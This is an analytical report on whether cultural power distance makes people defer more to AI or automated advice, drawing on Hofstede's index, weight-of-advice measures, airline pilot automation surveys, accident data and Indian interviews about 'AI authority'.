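# Power Distance and Deference to Algorithmic Authority

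## The hypothesis, its terms and how deference is measured

Power distance is the degree to which people accept and expect that power is unequally distributed. Social scientists mostly use the term to compare countries. In some countries, people think it normal for a manager to decide alone and for staff to carry out the decision; in others, staff expect the manager to consult them first. The research behind the term was about human bosses and subordinates. Researchers have more recently asked whether power distance also helps explain how people respond to machines, although the psychologist Robert Helmreich had already likened an airliner's cockpit computer to a crew member.

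The hypothesis is that where people readily accept hierarchy, they treat advice from an AI system presented as expert or official more like an order than a suggestion. For example, a clerk in a benefits office may think a claim is sound while the software on her screen recommends refusing it. The screen may show the name of a software firm or the seal of the ministry. If the hypothesis is right, showing the seal instead of the firm's name will make a clerk in a high power distance country considerably more likely to follow the recommendation, but will have much less effect on a clerk elsewhere.

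The hypothesis is narrower than the claim that people in hierarchical societies trust AI more, or the claim that people obey official-looking software. Either claim could be true even if the hypothesis is false. Most published studies vary only the culture or only the label, so what each study measured matters a great deal.

### The Power Distance Index

The Dutch social scientist Geert Hofstede defined power distance as the extent to which the less powerful members of institutions and organisations "expect and accept that power is distributed unequally". His first data came from surveys that IBM ran of its employees between 1967 and 1973. He averaged the answers for each country and converted the averages into a score, the Power Distance Index. Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones's *Culture and International Usability Testing* reports scores of 77 for India and 40 for the United States. The scale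 nominally runs from 0 to 100, but a few countries scored above 100. Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* (2015) records that Malaysia and Slovakia both scored 104 before he lowered their scores to 100 for users who wanted to keep within the range.

Hofstede and his colleagues revised the questionnaire several times. The current version, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), has four questions on power distance, each with five possible answers.

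| Question | Answers, from 1 to 5 | Answers that raise the index | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02. How important is it to have a boss you can respect? | utmost importance to very little or none | important | 35 |
| 07. How important is it that your boss consults you on decisions about your work? | utmost importance to very little or none | unimportant | 35 |
| 20. How often are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss, or students their teacher? | never to always | often | 25 |
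| 23. Should organisations avoid at all cost giving some subordinates two bosses? | strongly agree to strongly disagree | agreement | 25 |

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, reproduce the formula from the 2013 manual:

PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

Here m07 is the sample's average answer to question 07, and the other m terms are defined the same way. The constant C shifts the scores of all samples in a study by the same amount to bring them towards the middle of the range, so it does not affect the difference between any two of those samples.

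Fairly modest differences in people's answers can produce large gaps in the index, as an invented example shows. Suppose one sample averages 1.8 on question 02, 2.4 on question 07, 3.4 on question 20 and 2.6 on question 23. Its score is 35 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.8 = 41, plus the constant. Another sample averages 1.8, 2.2, 2.7 and 3.1 on the same questions, so its score is 35 × 0.4 − 25 × 0.4 = 4, plus the same constant. The gap is 37 points, the same as the published gap between India and the United States, although the two samples' averages differ by at most 0.7 points on any question.

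The formula yields a number for any group that fills in the form, but Hofstede spent years warning researchers not to compare that number directly with the published country scores. *Frequently asked questions*, from The Culture Factor, the company that now publishes those scores, states that a country score is meaningless without comparison. The comparison must be between matched samples, meaning people who are alike in every measurable respect except nationality. In 2013 Hofstede criticized an article in which researchers surveyed Arab students at a university in Sharjah and expressed surprise that the results differed from the scores of Arab IBM employees around 1970. Students and IBM staff differ in too many other ways for that comparison to work. He wrote that new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries, but that nobody should expect them to reproduce the scores themselves.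 An experimenter who surveys 100 Indian participants online and gets a score of 60 therefore cannot conclude that India has become less hierarchical.

### How well the index holds up

Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, put the four questions to 22,863 people, most of them students, in 57 countries. The new country scores correlated only weakly with the published ones (0.17 across the 51 countries that had both) and with scores that other researchers had pooled from studies of the 2000s (0.14 across 43 countries).

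The four questions also failed to form a consistent scale. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, which shows whether the items on a scale rise and fall together, and they commonly want at least 0.70. Gerlach and Eriksson found −0.71. A negative value means that the items, scored in the direction the manual prescribes, tend to correlate negatively with one another. When they kept only female students aged 18 to 28, to make the national samples more alike, alpha was still −0.34. The use of students doesn't explain the failure very well, because the same samples' scores on personal autonomy values correlated with nationally representative surveys at 0.65. Only the question about having two bosses correlated noticeably with the published power distance scores, at 0.54, and it is an odd question to measure power distance by.

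Hofstede had answered similar complaints about the 1994 version by saying that the country scores were well validated and that the scale must therefore be reliable. Gerlach and Eriksson call this a point based on faith. The problem does limited damage to the published power distance scores, however, because they come mainly from the older IBM questions and not from the 2013 questionnaire. The three-item IBM scale had an alpha of 0.84 across countries, and later studies with various instruments have reproduced the older pattern fairly well, although Gerlach and Eriksson add that journals may have been less willing to print failures, which would make that record look better than it is. A study that uses the published score of 77 for India therefore relies on a rough ranking that is half a century old and was first based on the staff of one company. A study that gives its own participants the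 2013 questions and computes a new index has a bigger problem, because the index may not measure any one thing.

A more recent test, Yi's *Re-Examining The Validity of Hofstede's Power Distance Dimension* (2026), replaced the official questions with forty new ones about power in personal relations, the family, the workplace and society. Yi collected answers from 1,238 employees in four countries. On a scale from 40 to 200, Mexico averaged 128.4, France 124.3, Great Britain 120.8 and New Zealand 115.3, which is the same order as Hofstede's. Yi also concludes that the gaps between countries have narrowed, but nobody had used this questionnaire before, so there are no earlier gaps to compare these with. The significance tests are unreliable too, because the F values and p values in the article do not match each other. The ranking may still be enough for picking a "high" and a "low" country for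 an experiment.

### Why a country score describes no individual

Yi's figures also show that scores overlap so much between countries that a person's country is weak evidence of how they feel about hierarchy. The standard deviation was 11.5 points among the Mexicans and 10.6 among the British, and the two averages were only 7.6 points apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen British employee would outscore a randomly chosen Mexican about three times in ten. An employee from New Zealand, the lowest-scoring of the four countries, would do so nearly one time in five.

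A deeper problem, which would remain even if the countries overlapped less, is that the index is a property of averages and can't be used to score individuals. Many people are surely afraid to contradict their boss but also badly want to be consulted. A woman like this would have her "personal index" raised by her fear and lowered by her wish for consultation, so she would look like someone with middling views on everything. Question 20 also concerns what people observe at work, while question 07 concerns what they would like. The two may go together across countries, because societies where bosses consult nobody are also societies where few people expect to be consulted, but they need not go together within one office. Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones are mistaken when they write that scores on Hofstede's model can be computed "unambiguously" for each individual. In their own experiment, on how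 Indian students respond to Indian and American interviewers, they sensibly used a different questionnaire.

Power distance belief, the individual counterpart, is a person's own acceptance of hierarchy. Researchers usually measure it by asking how much people agree with statements about how things ought to be. A typical statement, from McGraw Hill's *Self-Assessment* exercise for business students, is "Employees should follow orders from their boss without questioning those orders." Experimenters can also temporarily raise or lower the belief, for instance by having participants write in defence of hierarchy or equality. This lets them test the belief as a cause, which they can't do with nationality.

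The individual version is the older one. Duarte (2016) traces it to a theory that Mulder published in 1971, about the distance people feel between themselves and those with power over them, and complains that researchers have hardly tested its main assumptions on individuals. There is some evidence, however, about how people respond to human managers. Summereder, Streicher and Batinic (2014), in *Voice or Consistency?*, gave 258 students from ten countries a short story about a manager's decision. They varied either whether the manager let employees express a view or whether the manager applied the same procedure to everyone. They then asked how far the students trusted the manager and whether they would think of leaving. Having a say mattered only to students from countries low on the index, while consistent treatment also mattered to those from countries high on it. A follow-up with 161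 people in a single country produced the same pattern, so nationality alone does not explain it.

This result has a bearing on machines that Summereder and colleagues did not set out to study. Automated decision systems tend to give people very little say and to treat them quite uniformly. If the result carries over, people who accept hierarchy should mind that combination less than others do. But the hypothesis requires that they change their own judgement to fit a decision, not just that they mind it less.

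### Expert power and legitimate power

The labels "expert" and "official" can work for quite different reasons. The standard vocabulary comes from *The Bases of Social Power* (1959), in which the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven sorted influence into five kinds by its source. The two that matter here are expertise and legitimacy. The others are reward, coercion and referent power, which comes from attraction to or identification with the other person.

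Expert power is influence that comes from being thought knowledgeable or competent. A client follows a lawyer's advice on a point of law because the lawyer probably knows the answer. French and Raven expected such power to stay mostly within the expert's subject, so the client has no particular reason to follow the same lawyer's advice on treating a fever.

Legitimate power is influence that comes from a position thought to carry a right to direct others. A soldier who thinks the captain's plan is poor carries it out anyway, because the captain is entitled to give the order. French and Raven named three grounds on which people grant such a right: the values of their culture, their acceptance of a social structure, and designation by somebody who already has legitimate power. Software has no rank of its own, so any legitimate power it has probably comes from designation. When a hospital or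 ministry adopts a system, some of the institution's standing passes to the software.

Advice and directives differ in a similar way. Someone who receives advice still makes the decision, and risks only being wrong by ignoring it. A directive reserves the decision for someone else, so ignoring it is disobedience. The wording of a message does not settle which of the two it is. If an employee must justify rejecting a "recommendation" in writing to a supervisor, it is close to an order. People can also mistake a plain suggestion for an order, and this error is central to the hypothesis.

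Power distance should therefore matter more for official labels than for expert ones, because legitimate power rests on something close to acceptance of hierarchy. Linking power distance to expert power takes a further premise, that expertise confers rank in hierarchical societies. Writers on culture often assert this, and it may be true, but the answers to two of Yi's questions give some reason to doubt it. Average agreement that everybody in a company accepts all the boss's decisions ranged from 2.4 out of 5 among women in Hamilton, New Zealand, to 3.9 among men in Puebla, Mexico. Average agreement with "I have a great deal of respect for people with higher education" ranged only from 2.8 to 3.1 across groups. These are single questions, and comparing the extreme groups exaggerates the contrast for the boss. Still, the answers suggest that cultures differ in their deference to position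 but not much in their respect for learning.

The two kinds of power also call for different judgments of the person who defers. If a label convinces a doctor that a system is accurate, and she follows it for that reason, she is weighing evidence, perhaps badly. If she follows it while privately thinking it wrong, she has some other reason. An experiment can distinguish these cases by telling everyone the system's true accuracy and varying only its status. Alternatively, it can ask participants how accurate they think the system is and check whether the label still has an effect among those who give the same answer. A study that does neither can show that a label affects deference, but not why.

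### Algorithmic authority

The writer Clay Shirky popularized the phrase "algorithmic authority" in a 2009 blog post. He was describing processes such as Google's search ranking and Wikipedia, which combine many sources, none of them especially trustworthy, without any person vouching for the result. People come to rely on the output because it is usually good. In Shirky's account, it has authority once they notice that others rely on it too.

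Shirky also observes that people consult an authority partly to raise their chance of being right and partly to lower the penalty for being wrong. A student who takes a false date from a respected encyclopaedia gets more sympathy than one who takes it from a stranger. The clerk in the benefits office may follow the ministry's software to lower that penalty, without believing in it or feeling that it has any right to command her. If hierarchical workplaces also punish mistakes more harshly, such caution would look just like deference from the outside.

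In *Algorithmic Authority: The Case of Bitcoin* (2015), Caitlin Lustig and Bonnie Nardi used the term in a more directive sense, to mean the authority of algorithms to direct human action and to affect which information people consider true. They studied Bitcoin users, many of whom preferred its code to banks and governments that they distrusted, but who accepted that human judgement had to temper it. The case complicates any simple link between hierarchy and deference to machines, because these users turned to an algorithm to get away from official authority.

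Neither account makes algorithmic authority a fault. Following a good search engine, for example, is sensible. Researchers who studied AI authority in India later added the criticism that people grant this power without adequate evidence of what the system can do. This report therefore defines algorithmic authority as the accepted power of an automated system to direct what people do, beyond what evidence of its ability warrants. The last clause makes algorithmic authority hard to measure, because somebody has to establish how much deference the evidence warranted.

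### The weight of advice

The most common laboratory measure needs only three numbers. A participant estimates some quantity, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer.

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant is asked what percentage of a city's households own a car. She answers 40, sees the system's estimate of 48, and revises her answer to 44. Her weight of advice is (44 − 40) / (48 − 40) = 0.5, because she moved halfway to the system's estimate. She would have scored 0 by staying at 40 and 1 by adopting 48.

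The measure is unreliable when the first answer is close to the advice. A participant who begins at 47, sees 48 and ends at 49 scores 2, which suggests very strong deference even though the answer moved only two points. If the first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative score. Researchers usually drop such cases or limit the scores to the range from 0 to 1. This is reasonable, but the choice can alter a comparison between countries if one group starts closer to the advice than the other.

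The mean weight can hide important differences in how individuals respond. It is 0.5 in a group where everyone moves halfway toward the system's suggestion, but also in a group where half the people ignore the system and half copy it exactly. This difference matters for the hypothesis because people blend a suggestion with their own view, whereas they either obey an order or do not. If a label turned advice into something like an order, more participants should have a weight of exactly 1, and a study that reports only the mean would not show this increase.

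A high weight on advice shows excessive deference only if it exceeds the weight justified by the system's accuracy relative to the person's. If the person's errors and the system's errors are independent and have no consistent bias, the weight that minimizes the expected squared error of the final answer is s² / (s² + a²), where s is the typical size of the person's errors and a is that of the system's. When both are equally accurate, the ideal weight is 0.5. When the system's errors are half as large as the person's, the ideal weight is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so a participant who gives the advice a weight of 0.65 is deferring too little.

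Many decisions are yes or no, such as whether to approve a loan. For these, researchers count compliance or overrides. Compliance means following a system's output, whether it is presented as advice, a rule or an order. An override occurs when a person who has the power to reject a system's recommendation does so. The most informative cases are those where the person's initial judgment differed from the recommendation. A loan officer who would have refused the loan anyway has not deferred to the system, so a compliance rate that includes such decisions overstates the system's influence. Survey answers about trust are an even less direct measure of deference, because people can say they trust a system and then ignore its recommendations.

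### The hypothesis as an interaction

An experiment could give participants in two countries, one high on power distance and one low, the same advice from the same system, with an official label on the advice for half of the participants in each country. The hypothesis is a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of the label depends on the country. These figures for the average weight of advice are invented.

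| | Plain label | Official label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Case A:* high power distance country | 0.45 | 0.65 | +0.20 |
| *Case A:* low power distance country | 0.45 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| *Case B:* high power distance country | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| *Case B:* low power distance country | 0.45 | 0.50 | +0.05 |

Case A supports the hypothesis. The label adds 0.20 in one country and 0.05 in the other, and the difference between those effects, 0.15, is the interaction. In case B the label adds 0.05 in both countries, so it doesn't explain why people in the high power distance country take more advice. They take more advice of every kind, whoever it appears to come from, perhaps because they are less sure of their own answers or more used to relying on software.

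The column for the official label is identical in the two cases, so a study that shows everybody official advice and compares countries will find 0.65 against 0.50 either way and cannot distinguish between them. A study that varies the label in just one country might find the effect of 0.20, but it could not show whether culture contributed to it.

Detecting an interaction also requires a large sample. With four equal groups, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of the label's average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many people. If individual weights have a standard deviation of 0.35, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 0.15 interaction in case A, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, requires about 170 people in each group, or nearly 700 in all. A small study that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence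 that none exists. Limits on the scale can also hide an interaction. If people in one country already give plain advice a weight of 0.9, a label can't increase it much.

Even a clear result like case A would not show which feature of the country explains it. Countries high on power distance also tend to be more collectivist and are often poorer, and their people may have different experience with computers. The label can also be informative, because where the ministry's software has a good record, it is reasonable to give the ministry's seal more weight. Doing so would produce the same table. The best remedy is probably to measure power distance belief within a single country, where people live under the same ministries and use much the same software. If the label still has more influence on people who accept hierarchy than on their compatriots, national differences in the quality of official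 systems cannot be the reason.

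## Surveys of airline pilots' attitudes to automation

The idea that people might defer to a computer as they do to a superior came from 1990s research on airline crews. An airliner has two pilots, a captain and a more junior first officer, and safety depends on each catching the other's mistakes. NASA researchers had found that pilot error played a part in most crashes, so in the early 1980s airlines began to run courses to reduce it, now called crew resource management. The courses came to stress teamwork, teaching first officers to speak up plainly if they thought the captain had forgotten something.

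This training suited American and other Western crews better than others, which Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm list among its limitations in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*. Robert Helmreich's group at the University of Texas therefore began to survey pilots in many countries about command, rules and teamwork, so that trainers could adapt the courses. The group also asked about automation, which on an airliner means mainly the autopilot and the flight management computer. Pilots enter a route, altitude and speed, then monitor the automation as it flies the plane, and can take over.

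Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt published the first large set of results on automation in 1997, with answers from 5,879 pilots in 12 nations. The share of pilots who agreed with a statement differed between nations by an average of 53 percentage points across 11 statements. The spread between nations was about four times the spread between airlines of the same nation.

That ratio probably exaggerates the importance of nationality. If spread means the distance from the highest group to the lowest, it tends to grow with the number of groups. Even when all the groups vary to the same degree, the extremes of twelve groups lie on average 2.9 times as far apart as the extremes of two. The ratio of four is still larger than 2.9, and 53 points is a very large gap, so the national differences were surely real, though their cause is much less clear.

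*Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, a chapter written around 1999 by Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues, reports that pilots from high power distance cultures were more positive about automation and more likely to use it in all circumstances. As a possible reason, they suggest that pilots in some cultures may see the computer as "a high status, electronic crewmember not to be questioned", which they say is clearly inappropriate in many situations. On this view, a first officer who would not contradict the captain might also not contradict an autopilot that levelled off at the wrong altitude.

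The surveys test only the cultural half of the hypothesis, since nobody varied how the computer was described. Helmreich and colleagues also do not report asking pilots whether they thought of the computer as senior to them, although their explanation depends on pilots seeing it that way.

### Do pilots differ in power distance?

Helmreich and colleagues argued that national culture affects pilots' attitudes, although many people in aviation believed that the cockpit was free of culture. Pilots might be a poor group in which to look for national culture, because they share a profession, a technology and a strong self-image. Part of the group's case was a replication of Hofstede's dimensions that Ashleigh Merritt worked on as a doctoral student and postdoctoral fellow in the group. The researchers started from Hofstede's questions about work and added new ones about flying. They replicated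 three of his four dimensions, which were power distance, individualism and uncertainty avoidance (roughly, a dislike of ambiguity), but uncertainty avoidance replicated only when they redefined it as a belief in written procedures and unbreakable rules.

The Command Scale measures power distance by pilots' views on whether juniors should question their superiors and whether leaders should consult or dictate. Pilots from Morocco, the Philippines, Taiwan and Brazil scored highest, and pilots from Ireland, Denmark and Norway lowest.

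This ranking of countries by pilots' power distance agrees well with Hofstede's. *Culture and Plane Crashes* (Enomoto and Geisler, 2017) lists his scores for 68 countries, 16 of which also appear in the pilots' chart (leaving out a separate group of British pilots in Hong Kong). By this report's calculation, the two rankings correlate at 0.88. The pilots' ranking is therefore probably sound, and any weakness in the argument lies in what the researchers inferred from it.

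### A worked example from the published charts

Helmreich and colleagues rank countries by the Command Scale in one chart and by a combined score for preferring and relying on automation in another. Seventeen countries appear in both. The table and the calculation are original to this report. Rank 1 is the lowest score on each scale, and d is the difference between a country's two ranks.

| Country | Power distance rank | Automation rank | d | d² |
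|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| Norway | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| New Zealand | 3 | 9 | −6 | 36 |
| United States | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Germany | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweden | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| South Africa | 7 | 10 | −3 | 9 |
| Australia | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 9 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Italy | 10 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Cyprus | 11 | 14 | −3 | 9 |
| Malaysia | 12 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Mexico | 13 | 16 | −3 | 9 |
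| South Korea | 14 | 15 | −1 | 1 |
| Brazil | 15 | 17 | −2 | 4 |
| Taiwan | 16 | 13 | 3 | 9 |
| Philippines | 17 | 12 | 5 | 25 |

The last column adds up to 194. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, is then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1) = 1 − (6 × 194) / (17 × 288) ≈ 0.76

The direction of the first chart is certain because the text names the countries at both ends. The direction of the second depends on the statement that pilots from high power distance cultures were keener, which puts Brazil at the top and Switzerland at the bottom.

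The correlation of 0.76 is weaker support than it looks, because almost all of it comes from a single split. The ten countries lowest on power distance are also the ten least keen on automation. The two rankings are only weakly correlated among those ten (ρ = 0.18) and uncorrelated among the other seven (ρ = −0.04). Swiss pilots, for example, accepted hierarchy more than Danish pilots did but were the least keen on automation of all. If the order within each group were random, the split alone would still produce an average correlation of about 0.73.

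The missing gradient is not strong evidence against the hypothesis, because countries next to each other in a chart may differ so little that chance could easily scramble their order. But without a gradient, the 17 countries provide roughly one comparison, between a mostly rich, Western group and the rest. Anything else that divides the two groups will predict enthusiasm for automation about as well as power distance does.

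### What else divides the two blocks

Wealth is an obvious alternative explanation. Enomoto and Geisler's data include average income per person for 13 of the 17 countries. In those 13, automation preference has a rank correlation of −0.87 with income and 0.75 with power distance, so pilots from richer countries tended to be less keen on automation. Both correlations were again calculated for this report. The income figures are averages for 1990 to 2012, and with so few countries the difference in strength between the two correlations means little. But the charts give no reason to prefer power distance to wealth as an explanation.

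Wealth would presumably affect pilots' attitudes indirectly, through such things as the age of an airline's fleet or how much its pilots had flown by hand before joining. *Third-Culture Kid Pilots and Multi-Cultural Identity Effects on Pilots' Attitudes* (Chan and Harris, 2019) reports that the wider survey in Helmreich and Merritt's 1998 book covered 36 airlines in 23 countries and 13 types of aircraft. Pilots whose aircraft have clumsy automation may like automation less, wherever they come from. The small spread between airlines of one nation is some evidence against this explanation, but not against explanations that apply to a whole country, because airlines in the same country often share a regulator and flying schools.

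Individualism divides the 13 countries as cleanly as power distance does. The eight low on power distance all score at least 65 on Hofstede's individualism scale, and the other five score at most 38. Chan and Harris report that Helmreich and Merritt themselves found that individualism predicted pilots' preference for automation, because individualistic pilots felt that automation took control away from them. On this explanation, the gap exists because Western pilots resent the computer, and pilots elsewhere need not revere it. A survey that records only how much each group likes automation cannot distinguish Western resentment from reverence elsewhere.

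Pilots may also use automation because a rule tells them to. Pilots from Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines scored highest on the scale for rules and order, while those from Britain, Ireland and the United States scored very low. If an airline's manual requires the autopilot in cruise, a pilot who believes in following manuals will report using it. That pilot is deferring to the airline's authority, not the computer's, and would follow a paper checklist just as readily.

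Another possible explanation is that people in some countries are more likely to tick "agree" on any questionnaire. The same pilots answered the questions about both command and automation, so this habit could raise both scores. Statements worded in the opposite direction reduce this problem only if there are enough of them.

### What pilots say and what they do

All of this evidence comes from pilots' answers to questionnaires. Hutchins, Holder and Pérez (2002) objected in *Culture and Flight Deck Operations*, a review they wrote for Boeing, that attitudes are not behaviour. They also called the dominant approach to culture essentialist, meaning that it treats culture as something fixed inside the members of a nation that makes them act in a certain way. Someone who holds this view can infer how pilots behave in the cockpit from their questionnaire scores, without ever observing them there.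 Mumaw and Holder (2002) took up the criticism of essentialism in *What Do Cultural Dimensions Reveal about Flight Deck Operations?*

A pilot can like automation without deferring to it, for example by switching the autopilot off as soon as it does something odd. An Australian government survey of 1,268 airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region, which the Flight Safety Foundation distributed with Wiener's *Transition to Glass* (1999), found that pilots were very positive about automation in general. But most of them liked to fly part of each flight by hand, and they said the automation could still surprise them.

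*Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a draft from Hutchins's research group, questions whether pilots' answers to such surveys reflect their own experience. The group put 15 statements from a 1989 survey by Earl Wiener, and one new one, to pilots of Boeing 757s and 767s at a large American airline, and 562 gave usable answers. The airline and the aircraft were different from those in Wiener's survey, and pilots now had much more experience of automated cockpits. The pattern of answers was still almost the same as ten years before, including a split into two camps on statements that had divided Wiener's pilots.

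The researchers also interviewed pilots at another American airline who were about to learn to fly the highly automated Airbus A320. Those who had never flown an automated aircraft voiced the same worries as those who had. They expected the aircraft to do everything while they sat and watched, and they expected their skills to fade. The researchers concluded that pilots share a set of beliefs about automation and draw on them when they answer questionnaires. They used the beliefs they heard in the interviews to predict whether answers to ten of the survey statements would have one peak or two, and were right about nine. The result is less impressive because they had already seen the survey answers.

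One of the statements was "I use the automation mainly because my company wants me to." The researchers expected pilots to reject it, since American pilots pride themselves on making their own decisions. They also mention that several airlines, including this one, had recently stopped telling pilots to use the automation because the company had paid for it, and had started telling them to choose whatever level of automation suits the task. Pilots' attitudes to automation may therefore depend partly on what their airline last taught them. Airlines in different countries may well teach different things, and in a survey those differences would look like national culture.

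The national differences remain despite these criticisms. If pilots in Brazil and Switzerland pick up different beliefs about automation from the pilots they work with, that is a cultural difference, but it may have nothing to do with hierarchy. Counting how often pilots from each country overrule automation that is wrong would provide better evidence, but the surveys did not measure this.

### Pilots who share an employer

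Comparing pilots within one airline rules out many rival explanations. Chan and Harris surveyed 106 pilots who flew similar aircraft for a large international airline based in Hong Kong. They grouped the pilots by upbringing instead of nationality, as 47 Westerners, 21 Asians and 38 "third-culture kids", who had spent a significant part of childhood outside their parents' culture, attended an international school, or had parents from different cultures.

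Asian pilots liked automation most and Westerners least, with the third-culture pilots in between. This agrees with the old finding, but the effect was small, with cultural group accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation between Asian and Western answers. The significance test also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the answers of 106 pilots as about 420 independent observations, apparently by counting each pilot's answer to each item separately. Chan and Harris found no difference between the groups on a second scale, which measured reliance on automation. This result is more relevant because reliance is closer to deference than liking is, but 21 Asian pilots are too few to rule out a modest difference.

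The third-culture pilots are the most informative group because they matched the Western pilots on the Command Scale, where both wanted a flatter hierarchy than the Asian pilots, but liked automation significantly more than the Westerners and about as much as the Asians. If accepting hierarchy made pilots like automation, the third-culture pilots should have resembled the Westerners on both measures. They were also as individualistic as the Westerners, so resentment of lost control does not explain their answers either.

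Chan and Harris measured power distance a second time with Hofstede's 2013 questions, and the order was reversed, with Westerners scoring highest and Asians lowest. They suggest this is because many of the Asian pilots had trained together at the airline and saw their colleagues as schoolmates. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the 2013 questions do not form a consistent scale, as Gerlach and Eriksson found. On the other scale, the same Asian pilots were the most favourable of the three groups to strong command, although every group on average rejected autocratic captains.

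Pilots rated the statement "my company expects me to always use automation" from 1 to 5. Asian pilots averaged 4.30, third-culture pilots 3.53 and Western pilots 3.28. This was the widest gap on any of the 59 items, although all of these pilots worked for the same company. Chan and Harris see it as a sign of innate differences in how pilots perceive what the company wants.

Of the pilot survey results, this result comes closest to showing the effect of an official label, because one group saw much more institutional backing for the same autopilot than another did. But the difference may come from career history. Only 14 per cent of the Asian pilots had flown for another airline, compared with 94 per cent of the Westerners. A pilot who trained in the company's own programme may have heard its policy on automation more often, or may never have seen another policy. The item was also the most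 extreme of 59, and the most extreme of that many will usually look striking. The Asian pilots also did not report relying on automation more, whatever they thought the company expected.

Other attitudes of pilots also do not match the cultural scores. *Difference in attitudes toward Crew Resource Management based on nationality* (2019) reports significant national differences on three of five questions about that training, but the author could not match them to the nations' patterns on the cultural indices.

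### Cockpit design and accident records

Cockpits favour some cultures over others, which makes them a biased setting for comparing cultures. Merritt and Maurino's *Cross-Cultural Factors in Aviation Safety* (2004) points out that the United States and Western Europe are aviation's largest manufacturers and customers, so most cross-cultural encounters in aviation favour their people. Harris and Li's *Cockpit design and cross-cultural issues underlying failures in crew resource management* (2008) argues that modern flight decks and their standard procedures are built for low power distance. The design works only if junior pilots will challenge senior ones, so crews that find this hard are at a disadvantage.

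Deference to a captain can easily be mistaken for deference to a computer. Suppose that a captain enters the wrong altitude, the autopilot flies to it, and the first officer notices but keeps quiet. An observer would see two people letting a machine make a mistake. But the first officer may have no particular respect for the machine and may simply not want to correct the captain. To find out, one would have to see whether the same first officer stays silent when the computer makes an error that the captain had no part in.

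The same problem affects the use of crash statistics. A 1993 Boeing study found higher accident rates in countries with high power distance, and Malcolm Gladwell popularized the connection in *Outliers* (2008). He argued that first officers from these countries hint at danger when they should state it. His explanation concerns deference between people and does not involve automation.

Enomoto and Geisler tested whether power distance was linked to aviation accidents in 68 countries from 1970 to 2012. They predicted each country's number of accidents from its number of flights, income per person, precipitation in freezing months and power distance score. Each extra point of power distance was associated with about 0.5 more accidents over the whole period, a statistically significant result. The effect was small compared with that of traffic, since one standard deviation more power distance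 was associated with 0.06 standard deviations more accidents, against 0.98 for flights. Individualism predicted accidents about as well, in the opposite direction, but they never put the two in the same model, so they couldn't show which one matters.

A more basic fault is that the model predicts the number of accidents instead of the rate, so ten points of power distance add the same five accidents to Malta, which had fewer than 400,000 flights, as to the United States, which had nearly 300 million. The accident count also includes corporate jets and military transports, while the flight count covers only air carriers. Eleven Arab countries share one set of cultural scores because Hofstede scored them as a group, so power distance cannot explain why their accident rates range from 2.8 per million flights in Qatar to 135 in Sudan.

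Malaysia has the highest power distance score of the 68 countries. With Enomoto and Geisler's published coefficients, the model predicts about 70 accidents there, but the country had five in six million flights, less than a fifth of the American rate.

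## Interviews in India and records of chatbot use

The pilot surveys recorded how much crews from each country liked automation, but not why. Researchers have interviewed people about their reasons in India, which scores 77 on the Power Distance Index and where many people see AI as something to aspire to. If the hypothesis is right, an official label should make a large difference there.

### Willingness to accept AI decisions

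Shivani Kapania and colleagues (2022), in *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, interviewed 32 people in India and collected 459 survey responses. Of the survey respondents, 79.2 per cent were willing to accept decisions made by AI, and 73 per cent were willing even in high-stakes cases.

With 459 answers, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but it is less clear what people mean when they say they would accept a decision. One person may think the AI will probably be right, while another may expect it to be wrong fairly often but see no point in arguing. Only the second person is treating the decision like an order, and the percentages do not separate the two. The survey also did not compare India with another country or an official label with a plain one, so it tests neither half of the hypothesis.

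From the interviews, Kapania and colleagues concluded that people had granted AI algorithmic authority, which they called "AI authority". They found that acceptance involved four attitudes that left users vulnerable: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude.

To see how the four differ, suppose a loan app rejects a man's application. He shows faith if he assumes the app judged him correctly, without knowing how it works. He forgives it if he learns that it misread his income but applies again because he thinks any new system makes mistakes. He blames himself if he decides he must have filled in the form badly. He may also be grateful that the app considered him at all, since the local bank never had.

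Some of these attitudes are better evidence of respect for rank than others. Faith in the app's accuracy reflects expert power, and people forgive beginners at least as readily as they forgive superiors. Self-blame comes closest to how a subordinate might react to a boss's decision, but a user who suspects his own typing may just know from experience that a wrong entry produces a wrong result.

Kapania and colleagues traced much of AI's authority to factors outside the AI systems. People were surrounded by hopeful talk about technology. They also compared AI with the human institutions they already dealt with, some of which they had found corrupt or discriminatory, and thought a machine would probably treat them more fairly.

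### Distrust of institutions as a rival explanation

The comparison with corrupt institutions suggests that people may welcome an AI decision because it replaces an official they do not trust, which has little to do with respect for rank. The Bitcoin users Lustig and Nardi studied had a similar motive for preferring code to the banks and governments that had let them down.

Country-level data will rarely separate the two explanations. The index partly measures whether subordinates are afraid to contradict their superiors, and where they are, superiors probably face fewer consequences for misconduct. If so, countries with high power distance will also tend to have more officials whom people would gladly replace with a machine. A survey could then find that acceptance of AI rises with the index even if no respondent felt any deference to rank.

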